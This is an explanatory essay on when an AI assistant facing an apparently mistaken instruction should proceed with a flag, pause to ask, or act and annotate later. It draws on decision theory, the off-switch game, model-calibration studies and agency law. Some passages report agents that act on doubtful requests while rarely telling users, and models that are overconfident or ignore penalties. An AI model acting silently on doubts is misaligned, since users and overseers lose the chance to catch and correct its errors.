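# When an instruction looks mistaken: proceed with a flag, or pause and ask?

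## Three ways to respond to an instruction that looks wrong

An AI assistant is a computer program that carries out tasks people describe in ordinary language. Some assistants only write text, while others, called agents, also use tools to send email, edit files, book flights and run code. People sometimes make mistakes in their instructions, and when an assistant has good reason to suspect one, it has to decide whether to carry on, stop and ask, or act and explain later.

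Suppose a user asks an assistant to prepare a payment reminder for 400 customers and gives the due date as "31 April". April has 30 days, so the user probably meant the last day of the month, but they could have got the month wrong and meant 31 March or 31 May. If the assistant only drafts the text, it can write 30 April and point out the change, and the user can quickly correct a bad guess. If it sends the emails itself and the user meant 31 May, it will have told all 400 customers to pay a month early.

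### The responses

The drafting assistant in this example uses *flag-and-proceed*, which means it does the task and states the suspected error, or the assumption it made, along with the result. If it used *pause-for-confirmation*, it would stop before the action in doubt and wait for the user to answer a question such as "April has 30 days. Should the reminder say 30 April?" If it used *act-then-annotate*, it would take an action that changes something in the world, such as sending the emails, and report its doubt only afterwards.

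Flag-and-proceed and act-then-annotate can look identical on the screen, because either way the user reads something like "I used 30 April because there is no 31 April." The user can still correct the date if that note appears below a draft, but it is too late if the note appears below a list of 400 sent emails.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a standard for agents around this difference. Every request takes some claims for granted (here, that the due date is a real day). For each claim, the agent must have seen that it holds, have the user's answer, or have told the user about the doubt while somebody can still undo the act. The standard therefore allows act-then-annotate when an assistant moves a file to another folder, because the user still has time to move it back, but not when it sends an email, which can't be undone. *EVA-Bench* (2026),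 a framework for grading voice agents, takes the same position on an agent that commits a caller to an action after giving the wrong idea of its cost: "an after-the-fact correction doesn't undo it".

Another response is *silent compliance*, where the assistant carries out the instruction without mentioning the suspected error. In this case, it could write emails that say 31 April, or change the date to 30 April without telling the user. Changing the date would usually be more helpful. But if the user meant 31 May, it is arguably worse, because anyone who reads "31 April" can see that it's a mistake, while "30 April" looks correct.

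When an assistant doesn't mention an error in an instruction, an observer can't tell whether it noticed the error and kept quiet or never noticed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which is about agents that research a question and write up the answer, sorts responses by visible behavior: the agent asked, it stated an assumption and proceeded, or it gave no sign that it recognized a problem.

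### Between asking and acting

Engineers described options between stopping and proceeding without checking long before language models existed. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank set out in 1978. At one level, the computer acts if the human approves. At successively higher levels, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts, acts and then informs the human, or acts and informs the human only on request.

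An assistant with 400 reminders to send can do the undisputed work before asking about the date. It can assemble the mailing list, match each customer to an unpaid balance, and write everything except the date. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends something close to this for any step that creates a real commitment. In its "commitment pause", the agent finishes all the preparation, tells the user which action comes next and what effect it will have, and goes ahead only once the user has approved that particular action. The pause adds little delay, because the emails can go out as soon as the user answers one question. However, this works only if the preparation doesn't depend on the answer. If the list consists of customers whose invoices fall due by the disputed date, the assistant may have to rebuild it.

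Another option is to do a reversible version of the task. A *reversible action* is one whose effects somebody can easily undo before they do harm. Saving 400 messages as drafts is reversible, and scheduling them for nine the next morning is reversible until nine. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, describes a general arrangement of this kind, in which people authorise in advance a set of reversible actions with limited consequences. The machine takes those actions on its own, and a person can halt it in real time and audits a sample afterwards.

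While the assistant waits for an answer about the date, it can also do work that doesn't depend on that answer, such as reconciling last month's accounts. Problems arise when later steps rely on its guess. If the assistant puts 30 April into a cash-flow forecast while it waits, two documents may need correcting once the user replies, and the user knows about only one of them.

The assistant can also ask with a stated default: "I'll send these with 30 April at 5 pm unless you tell me otherwise." This is Sheridan and Verplank's limited time to veto, and it caps the delay. But silence is poor evidence of consent, since the user may be in a meeting all afternoon. To that user, the assistant simply acted and left a note. The assistant can instead default to holding ("I'll hold these until I hear from you"), but that is the same as pausing for confirmation. The main decision is therefore which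 default to choose, and sending makes sense only if a late reminder would do more damage than a wrong one.

### What the choice depends on

The assistant should first consider the chance that its reading is wrong, which is not the same as the chance that the instruction contains an error. The date 31 April is certainly an error, but the assistant's correction is only probably right. If the user had written "all 400 customers" and the customer file held 412, even the error would be in doubt, since twelve of them may owe nothing. The assistant can test some readings before asking the user. If the invoices carry a due date of 30 April, for example, that largely settles the question. Zhao and colleagues advise looking when a read-only check can settle the matter and asking the user when none can. Sometimes an odd instruction is deliberate, as when a developer uses 31 April to test whether billing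 software rejects impossible dates.

*Stakes* are the size of the loss if the wrong action goes ahead and isn't corrected. A mistaken payment reminder means annoyed customers, a day of phone calls and perhaps some late payments. A mistaken court filing or drug dose could do far more harm. The loss may also fall on people who had no part in the exchange. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The 400 customers are in a similar position, because the assistant's note about April goes to the user and not to them.

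Reversibility is separate from stakes, and a sent email is hard to reverse. A second message can correct the date, but by then some customers have paid early, complained or decided that the first message was a scam. Shi and DiFranzo observe that a rollback can restore a code repository, while a sent message remains public, and that a checkpoint that appears after payment or delivery "records consent too late".

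These considerations have to be weighed against what the user loses while the assistant waits, including their interrupted attention. If the reminders have to go out today, an hour's delay may matter more than the date. Frequent interruptions can also do longer-term harm. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval produce habituation, fatigue and superficial consent. A user who is asked about every comma learns to click yes, and will probably also approve an impossible date like 31 April.

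A flag helps only if someone reads it in time. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, notes that businesses sometimes run Claude in automated pipelines with no human user. A flag in such a pipeline goes into a log. Even when there is a reader, placement matters a lot. A note beside the date in a ten-line draft is hard to miss, but the same note may be overlooked in a long report on a long job, or left out of a short one. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a concise summary can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred.

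These factors depend on each other. If a mail system lets its user recall messages for ten minutes, sending is reversible only if the user reads the flag within that time. A low chance of error justifies acting on a guess about a draft, but not about a bank transfer. Weighing the factors is mostly a matter of judgment, though a calendar assistant called LookOut did it by explicit calculation.

### From chat to tools

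In a *conversational setting*, the assistant produces text that a person reads before anything happens. In an *agentic setting*, it uses tools to act itself, often over many steps with nobody watching. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe conversational failures as informational and agentic failures as operational. A chatbot's user can notice a wrong answer and discard it, but an agent's wrong action has already changed a record or moved money.

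Run the reminder through both settings and one factor stays put. 30 April is exactly as good a guess for an agent as for a chatbot. Nearly everything else shifts:

- The action stops being reversible, because delivery replaces drafting.
- The stakes grow from one person's minor edit to 400 people's wrong information.
- The flag loses its guaranteed reader. In a chat, the user has to look at the draft in order to use it. An agent's user may not look at anything until the job is over.
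- The cost of delay usually rises as well. A chat user is sitting there and can answer in seconds, while a question from an agent at two in the afternoon may wait until evening with the whole job stuck behind it.

The agentic case is hard because the first three changes favour stopping, while the last favours carrying on. People hand work to agents so that they don't have to watch it; Shi and DiFranzo call the reduction in step-by-step supervision "part of the product". An agent that stops at every doubt makes the user supervise it again. The choice is usually easier in a chat. A flagged draft gives the user the question and a probable answer together, so asking first is rarely worthwhile unless the draft would take a long time to produce or the possible readings lead to completely different drafts.

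Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that in multi-step work, when an agent makes an unverified assumption at its second step, the later steps build on it. An agent that settles on 30 April, for example, might then send the reminders, schedule late fees for 1 May and mark non-payers as overdue. They add that an agent that proceeds despite doubt typically leaves no record of what it didn't know. Even a note that comes too late to prevent anything therefore has some value, because whoever cleans up can use it to see where to start.

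The setting is an imperfect guide, because what matters is whether a person can catch a wrong guess before it has consequences. A coding agent that edits files under version control is acting, but its user can reverse the edits with one command because version control keeps every earlier version. When another program automatically mails a chatbot's draft, nobody reads it first, even if the setting looks like an ordinary chat.

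### Wrong details and missing ones

A due date of 31 April is an *apparent mistake*, which is something in an instruction that probably does not match what the person wants, such as a wrong value, a contradiction or a dropped "not". A *missing detail* is information that the task needs but the instruction leaves out. For example, a request for a reminder might give no due date. Researchers call such an instruction *underspecified*.

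A missing detail differs from one that looks wrong because it prevents the assistant from following the instruction as given, even though the same question ("What date did you mean?") would settle both. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian imagine a payroll tool that requires an employee identifier, an amount and a reason. A user who writes "give Sarah a bonus", without saying which Sarah or how much, has not given the agent enough information to make a valid call unless it invents the missing values.

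An assistant can carry out a mistaken instruction. It can write "31 April" in an email as easily as any other text, so nothing forces it to stop. *Just Do It!?* (2025) shows an agent that was told to set an air conditioner to 160°F, about 71°C, and did so. A dropped "not" can be even harder to catch, because every step of "Send the reminder to customers who have paid" will succeed.

Software occasionally prevents the assistant from following a mistaken instruction as written. A form field that accepts only real dates will reject 31 April, so the assistant has to deal with the mistake. Worse, some date functions silently convert 31 April to 1 May, a date that neither the user nor the assistant chose.

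Most experiments on when an assistant should ask for clarification use instructions with missing details, often made by deleting part of a complete instruction. *LHAW* (2026), for example, removes segments from instructions for long tasks and checks whether the agent begins critical work before asking about them. Most of the clarification tests listed in *AgentAbstain* (2026) concern ambiguous or missing information, though one, Noisy-ToolBench, also includes factual errors.

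Two other exceptions come closer to the 31 April example. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) plants plausible but incorrect reasoning in the instructions it gives to agents, and *XYEval* (2026) examines how agents respond to misleading suggestions from users. Even so, an agent can often test a wrong theory about a software bug by running the code, while there may be nothing it can run to find out which date the user meant.

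An experiment that deletes details from instructions can measure what an agent gains by asking, or how openly it states its assumptions. It is much weaker evidence about whether the same agent would stop when an instruction is complete and executable but wrong.

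## LookOut: a calendar assistant that calculated when to ask

LookOut was an add-on for Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. Each time a user opened a message, it estimated the probability that they would want to schedule a meeting or check their calendar. It then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing. The program chose by comparing what each option was worth to the user on average, as Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research explained in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999).

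When an email suggested lunch on Thursday, LookOut had no instruction from its user, so it had to guess what the user wanted. The same calculation works for an instruction that looks mistaken.

### Act, ask or do nothing

The probability came from a text classifier, a program that sorts documents by their wording. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It kept learning from each user, because LookOut stored a message as another relevant example if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it.

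Call this probability p. LookOut either acts (A) or doesn't (¬A), and the user either has the goal of scheduling something (G) or doesn't (¬G), which makes four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of an option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

- Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)
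- Not acting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

On a graph with p along the bottom, each of these is a straight line. Not acting is better on the left, where the user probably doesn't want the calendar, and acting is better on the right. The lines cross at a threshold, p\*, and LookOut should act only above it. To find the threshold, set the two expressions equal and collect the terms:

p × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

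The first bracket, a, is what the user gains if LookOut acts when they have the goal, and the second, b, is what they lose if it acts when they don't. Then pa = (1 − p)b, which gives the threshold p\* = b/(a + b). If a and b are equal, the threshold is one half. If an unwanted appointment window does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, LookOut has to be 90% sure that the user has the goal.

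Here are some made-up utilities, with a row for asking:

| | User wants the calendar | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Without the last row, a is 0.6, b is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.4. Horvitz points out that these values change with the situation. An unwanted window is worse if the user is concentrating on something else. Lowering its utility from 0.6 to 0.1 raises the threshold to 0.6. A user in a hurry loses more when LookOut fails to help, which lowers the threshold.

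Asking adds a third line. A question usually bothers an uninterested user less than an unwanted window does, and it serves an interested user slightly less well than immediate action. With the figures above, asking is worth 0.9 whatever the user wants. Doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6p, which is less than asking once p exceeds about 0.17. Acting is worth 0.6 + 0.4p, which is more than asking once p exceeds 0.75. There are now two thresholds, and LookOut should ask when p is between them. If questions annoyed this user enough to reduce both values in the bottom row to 0.75, asking would never be the best option. Even at p = 0.4, where asking compares best with the alternatives, acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.76.

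Doctors use the same calculation. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. The model uses four utilities and two crossing lines.

LookOut's users could set the utilities themselves or set the two thresholds directly. The program also had ways to reduce the harm from a bad guess. If it couldn't work out which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. If nobody answered its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It could safely treat silence as a no, because a user who wanted the calendar could still open it by hand.

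### Applying the comparison to a doubtful instruction

A user who tells an assistant to send payment reminders certainly wants something done. The doubt is over which version they want, so the main choice is between flag-and-proceed and pause-for-confirmation. The comparison below adapts LookOut's arithmetic to that choice. It is only an illustration: the formula isn't Horvitz's, and the dollar figures are invented. It uses five quantities:

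- q is the chance that the assistant's reading of the instruction is wrong.
- L is the loss if the error stands.
- f is the chance that somebody reads the flag in time.
- r is the share of L that they can then undo.
- c is the cost of asking, including the delay.

Suppose the assistant's reading has a chance q of being wrong, and acting on a wrong reading causes a loss L. If the assistant goes ahead and is wrong, there is a chance f that somebody sees the flag and recovers a share r of the loss, which leaves L(1 − fr) on average. The expected loss from going ahead is therefore qL(1 − fr). Pausing causes a loss of c if the user's answer is reliable, so the assistant should pause when c < qL(1 − fr).

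Because f and r multiply each other, a flag is worthless if either is zero.

For the reminder dated 31 April, suppose there is a 30% chance that the user didn't mean 30 April:

| Situation | L | f | r | c | Expected loss from going ahead | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes a draft | $20 | 1 | 0.95 | $5 | $0.30 | Flag and proceed |
| The assistant sends 400 emails | $2,000 | any | 0 | $5 | $600 | Pause |
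| As above, but the user is unreachable and the reminder is useless tomorrow | $2,000 | any | 0 | $800 | $600 | Proceed on the best guess |
| The assistant sends with a delay, during which the user can cancel | $2,000 | 0.5 | 1 | $5 | $300 | Pause |

The first two answers hardly depend on q. Even if 30 April were certainly wrong, going ahead with the draft would lose only $1, so a $5 question is never worthwhile. For the emails, pausing is better whenever q is above 0.0025. The third case is much closer. If q were above 0.4 instead of 0.3, the assistant should hold the emails and accept that the reminder will be useless.

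A send delay halves the expected loss from $600 to $300, but that is still far more than the cost of asking. The delay changes the decision only when asking costs between $300 and $600, perhaps because the user is in meetings all day and glances at their phone between them. It does little for a user who is completely out of reach, since someone who can't answer a question probably won't see a flag either.

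### The best moment for a question

LookOut also had to time its offers of help. Horvitz found that people reading long messages took longer to be ready to deal with their calendar, so the program waited longer before interrupting them on those messages.

An agent in the middle of a long task has a reason to ask early, because the answer becomes less useful with each step the agent builds on a guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly this happens. They took 84 tasks whose instructions lacked a detail and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. In one set of tasks, when the instruction left the goal unclear, agents that learned it at the 10% mark succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. This fell to 50% at the 30% mark and 39% at the 70% mark, about the same as for agents that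 never learned the goal. Information about which data to use remained somewhat useful until about halfway.

Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to commitment, the share of steps so far that depend on the missing detail. An answer is worth at most its original value times the uncommitted share. Their study covered missing details, but a wrong date spreads through later steps in the same way, and r shrinks as it does. When the researchers let three models from late 2025 decide when to ask, the questions came late. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

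### When the user's answer may be wrong

All of this assumes that the user answers correctly. But the person answering is the one who wrote "31 April".

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, which is worth some unknown amount U to the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth nothing. Or it can announce its plan and wait, so that the human can either allow the action or switch the robot off. A perfectly rational human allows the action only when U is positive. The value of waiting is then

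E[max(U,0)] − max(E[U],0)

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The first term is the average result when the human blocks every harmful action and allows every good one. The second is the best the robot can do without asking.

Suppose that sending the reminders is worth $800 if the date is right and $2,000 less if it is wrong, so U is −$1,200 for a wrong date. Sending on the assistant's guess is then worth 0.7 × $800 − 0.3 × $1,200, or $200 on average. If the user can veto a wrong date, the average is 0.7 × $800, or $560, so waiting is worth $360. If the user's answer also supplies the right date, the reminders always go out correctly and are worth the full $800, which is $600 more than guessing, as in the table. "What date did you mean?" is therefore a better question than "OK to send?", provided it takes the user no longer to answer.

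Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the value of waiting for a rational human is never negative, however confident the robot is. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that this result depends on human feedback having no downside. When asking has a downside, the assistant must again weigh the value of a question against c.

If the user approves 10% of wrong dates and vetoes 10% of right ones, the value of waiting falls from $360 to $268. It reaches zero when they are wrong about 39% of the time. The kind of mistake also matters. A user who clicks yes to everything is wrong only when the date is wrong, which is 30% of the time, but their approval is worthless because the assistant sends exactly what it would have sent without asking. An agent that asks too often can train its user into this habit, and its questions then take up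 the user's time without preventing any errors.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes random mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. The robot then has less reason to wait when the human is more erratic or the robot is more certain. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error and shows that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics.

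Doctors face the same problem with inaccurate tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes Pauker and Kassirer's approach, which sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold the doctor shouldn't test, and above the higher one they should treat without testing. The less accurate the test, the closer together the thresholds are. An assistant with an unreliable user likewise has a narrower range in which asking makes sense.

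#### What each side knows

Even a perfectly rational user can give a bad answer if they don't know what the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The code works on either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the user's operating system, with equal probability. The assistant knows which version the code suits, and the user knows which version they have. The payoffs for running it are:

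| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission without describing the code, a user with version 1.0 should refuse and a user with version 2.0 should agree, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. Running the older code loses 1 at worst, but the newer code can crash the computer.

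If the assistant could tell the user which version the code was for, the user would allow it only when the versions matched, and the average would be 2. So the content of a question can matter as much as the decision to ask it. A user who is told "April has 30 days, and the invoices are due on the 30th" is much more likely to answer correctly than one who is only asked for approval.

#### Overriding the instruction

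In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that receives a series of orders from someone who sometimes gives the wrong one. The robot can obey each order, or it can use all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants and act on that. They prove that the best robot that acts on its estimate does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Always obeying is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake.

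However, the proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what people might want. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Including irrelevant things in the model was much less harmful, since it made the robot more obedient and still let it improve on the orders. For example, a developer might type 31 April on purpose to test billing software. An assistant whose model leaves out this possibility will confidently "correct" the date and ruin the test.

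Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey its first several orders while it tests whether its model can explain each one. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience. Their robot can't ask questions, and an assistant that can has even less reason to override an order silently.

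### Where the numbers would come from

The cost of an interruption is probably the easiest of the five quantities to measure. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible (2003) asked users how many dollars they would pay to avoid different interruptions in different situations. Their software estimated how likely each situation was from computer activity, calendar entries, sound and video, then averaged the dollar values, weighted by those probabilities. If a user would pay $6 to avoid a question during a presentation and $1 otherwise, and there is an 80% chance that they are presenting, the expected cost is $5. This figure covers the user's attention, but the assistant still has to add the cost of delaying the task.

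The probability q is harder to find. Horvitz could train LookOut on examples because it did one narrow job, but a general assistant receives instructions of every kind, and nobody has a labelled collection of them all. The obvious substitute is to ask the language model how sure it is.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Value of Information*. Their method has the model estimate how likely each of the user's possible intentions is, then simulate the answers to each possible question and calculate how much they would improve its final decision. It asks only if the improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But in a test that mixed animal guessing with diagnosis, it scored −0.96 when the penalty was highest, while never asking scored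 0. With accurate estimates, the method shouldn't do worse on average than never asking, so the model presumably overestimated how much its questions would help.

#### Overconfidence

Other studies find that models are often overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models estimate the probability that code written by the same model had solved a programming task. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, while its actual success rate was 22%. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap narrowed when the researchers told the models to look for bugs first.

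The gap between confidence and accuracy varies between newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers and was right about 82% of the time. The confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to its accuracy, though it was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. These are the nearest measurements, but judging an answer or a piece of code isn't quite the same as judging one's reading of an instruction.

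With a gap like that, the assistant handling the reminders would be 98% confident and set q at 0.02, when the real value is 0.18. If $2,000 is at stake, it calculates an expected loss of $40 instead of $360, but it still pauses because a question costs only $5. If $200 is at stake, it calculates a loss of $4 instead of $36, so it proceeds, saving $5 but taking on an expected loss about seven times as large. Moderate overconfidence therefore causes mistakes at middling stakes, where the decision is close. An assistant that is 99.9% sure would send all 400 emails without asking even with $2,000 at stake.

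One remedy is to correct the model's stated confidence against a record of how often it was right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents' confidence is useful for ranking cases but needs this correction before anyone can read it as a probability. But correction can't add information the estimates lack. After Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates to match its success rate almost exactly, the estimates still barely distinguished its successes from its failures.

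Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, but also that an underconfident one will be ineffective. An assistant that sets q too high will ask about everything.

#### Acting on the estimate

A model also has to act on its confidence estimate. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong one. The best policy is to answer only when confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which is LookOut's threshold with a = 1 and b = λ. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything. When the researchers applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence, scores improved considerably. On a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano's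 average at high penalties rose from −0.69 to almost zero.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found more of a connection between a model's confidence and whether it answered. Google's Gemma 27B tended to decline questions when its confidence was below about 39%, and declined more of them when the instructions set a higher threshold. But it gave its own confidence too little weight, since an extra percentage point of confidence offset only about two thirds of a point increase in the threshold. The studies' results may differ partly because Gemma received a threshold, while Wang and colleagues' models had to work one out from the penalty.

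This favours an arrangement like LookOut's, in which the classifier estimated a probability and separate code compared it with the thresholds. A language model could likewise estimate q, and ordinary software could correct that estimate and decide whether to pause.

#### Stakes

L. Dong and colleagues didn't have to estimate the stakes because they set them, making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. An assistant with access to someone's email isn't given such values. It may not know whether a late reminder will annoy a customer or end a contract, and the user may not know either.

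Reversibility is easier to recognise, and agents seem to respond to it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* reports that agents were more willing to act on a doubtful request when somebody could undo the action, but they rarely mentioned the doubt. In one test, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about it in no more than half of the runs where they acted. In the comparison above, these agents relied on a high r while leaving f close to zero, but a user who doesn't know about a mistake won't undo it.

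The assistant often needs only a rough idea of L. In the 31 April example, sending without asking would be wrong whether the loss was $200 or $20,000. Horvitz also notes that a system needn't calculate expected utilities, because designers or users can choose the thresholds directly. A business that has its agent confirm every email to a customer has in effect set the threshold for acting alone so high that the agent never reaches it. The agent will ask some unnecessary questions, but the business doesn't have to trust its estimate of q or L.

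## What the law expects of an agent given a doubtful order

People were acting on badly written instructions long before software was. When a broker or banker guessed what an order meant and the person who gave it (the *principal*) was unhappy with the result, a court had to decide who should bear the loss. That meant working out when a sensible agent would guess and when they would ask first.

### The sugar order

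In 1872 a dispute over a cargo of sugar reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. A merchant had written to his agents to order 500 tons, at a maximum price covering cost, freight and insurance. He added that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them get a suitable ship. The agents shipped 400 tons.

If the merchant wanted a single cargo of 450 to 550 tons, 400 tons was too little. But the agents could also read the letter as an order to send what they could get within the price, with the 50-ton margin only giving them some choice of ship. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), the House of Lords decided that the agents had carried out the order, reversing a lower court. Senior judges had read the same letter differently, which suggests that it was ambiguous.

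The case now stands for the general rule that an agent who honestly and reasonably takes an instruction to mean one thing, and acts on it, doesn't break its contract even if the principal meant something else. The UK Supreme Court explained this in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). The rule makes sense because the principal chose the words and could have chosen clearer ones. If agents had to pay for every reasonable reading that turned out to be wrong, they would refuse vague orders or charge extra for the risk.

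The protection could be broad. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al*, a 1921 case from Ceylon, a London merchant named Samuel Weiss had telegraphed his agent in India, asking him to get a seller to renew an expired offer. The agent thought he was also supposed to accept the renewed offer, so he did, and the court held Weiss to the contract. The agent could probably have checked within a day or two, since in another deal between the same parties, the seller in Colombo answered a telegram from London by the following day.

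### When asking became cheap

By 1983 judges were less forgiving of guesses. In the Court of Appeal case *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a company in Singapore had sold cloves to buyers in India. After hearing that the ship and its cargo were lost, the buyers persuaded an Indian court to stop Punjab and Sind Bank from paying under a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. European Asian Bank then sued in England.

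One of the judges, Robert Goff, accepted that agents normally expect to act on an order without further discussion. But he said that if the ambiguity in an order is obvious from the document itself, it may well be right for the agent to have the principal clarify it first, "if time permits", especially given "the facilities of modern communications".

The last two points concern c, the cost of asking in the LookOut comparison. An honest and reasonable reading still protects the agent, but what counts as reasonable now depends partly on how easily the agent could have asked. Guessing may be the only sensible way to get the sugar shipped if a reply takes weeks, but an agent who can see two possible meanings has little excuse for picking one when a five-minute phone call would settle it.

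Goff's cautious wording covers only an ambiguity that the agent can see. An agent who honestly sees only one meaning has no reason to ask. Weiss's agent may have been in that position.

#### The cheque with the wrong number

In the case nearest to the reminder dated 31 April, a customer sent his bank a telegram telling it not to pay a cheque he had written. He gave the correct payee and amount but the wrong cheque number. The bank paid the cheque, and he sued.

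The Court of Appeal decided in 1926 that the bank should have suspected a mistake and asked the customer before it paid. The House of Lords then found for the bank on the facts, but the Supreme Court has said that the Lords expressed no doubt about the principle that a bank must take reasonable care over an instruction like this.

Each detail in the telegram was clear on its own, but the details didn't fit together, just as the day and month in "31 April" don't. So an agent may have to ask about an apparent mistake as well as about an ambiguous phrase. Asking was also safer here, because the bank could still pay the cheque after a short delay but would struggle to get the money back once it had paid.

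### A clear order from a deceived customer

A bank acts as its customer's agent when it makes a payment. It has to act quickly, and the payment may be very hard to reverse. *Philipp v Barclays* was about what a bank must do when a customer's instruction is completely clear but a terrible mistake.

In February 2018 a fraudster contacted Fiona Philipp's husband, claimed to be working with the authorities on a fraud investigation, and convinced the couple that they had to move their money to "safe accounts". In March Mrs Philipp went to her bank, Barclays, twice and told it to send a total of £700,000 to two companies' accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The couple lost all of this money, which was most of their life savings. She argued that Barclays should have refused to pay because it had good reason to suspect fraud.

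The Supreme Court rejected this argument. If a customer has enough money in the account and gives a valid, clear instruction, the bank's ordinary duty is to carry it out promptly, however unwise the payment looks. The duty to take reasonable care applies when the instruction is unclear, its validity is in doubt, or the bank has a choice about how to carry it out, but it doesn't give the bank a reason to disobey a valid, clear one.

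Mrs Philipp's lawyers also argued that she hadn't "really intended" to send money to criminals. The court replied that an intention based on a false belief is still a real intention. Her instruction matched what she wanted to do, but she was mistaken about the facts. A user who tells an AI assistant "customers who have paid" when they mean "customers who have not paid" hasn't asked for what they want. The decision is therefore a better guide to a user who deliberately asks for something unwise than to one who has left out a word.

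#### Why the phone calls didn't help

Barclays paused before each payment to phone Mrs Philipp and check that she had made the request and wanted to go ahead. Both times she said yes. The calls failed because, as far as the judgment shows, Barclays told her nothing she didn't already know, which is also why "OK to send?" is a weak question.

The Supreme Court considered an Australian case, *Ryan v Bank of New South Wales* (1978), which suggests when an agent should hold off on carrying out a clear order. The judge in that case imagined a carrier who is told to leave goods on a factory's loading platform but arrives to find the factory on fire. It would be unreasonable to leave the goods there. He thought a bank likewise should not make a payment if it knows something that would obviously make the customer change their mind.

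The Supreme Court didn't decide whether this is the right test, but it pointed out that the test only works when the bank knows something the customer doesn't. Mrs Philipp already knew how much she was sending and where, so those facts couldn't justify holding the payment. A police warning might be different, and it may be right for a bank to pass that on and check with the customer again before it pays.

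An assistant can use the same distinction. If the user asks for reminders with the date 30 April but the invoices have 30 May, the assistant should tell them, because they may not know. If the assistant merely thinks a payment is large, the user probably knows that already. But someone who accidentally types an extra zero doesn't know they have done it, so repeating the amount back to them can give them new information.

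#### The limits of the duty

A bank doesn't have to break the law for its customer. For example, it commits an offence if it makes a transfer that it suspects would help someone use criminal property, unless it gets authorisation first. But an honest worry about legal trouble generally isn't enough to justify refusing an order. In 2011 New Zealand's Supreme Court ruled against a bank that had refused to make a payment because it reasonably believed it would be assisting a breach of trust. The bank had no defence because there was no evidence of any wrongdoing.

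A bank's duty also changes when somebody else gives the order on the customer's behalf. If the bank has reasonable grounds to believe that a company director is using a payment to steal from the company, it must check with the company before it pays, because the director's authority to give payment orders doesn't extend to fraud. An assistant faces a similar problem when it reads an email with an instruction to pay an invoice. The instruction may be clear, but the user may not have authorised it.

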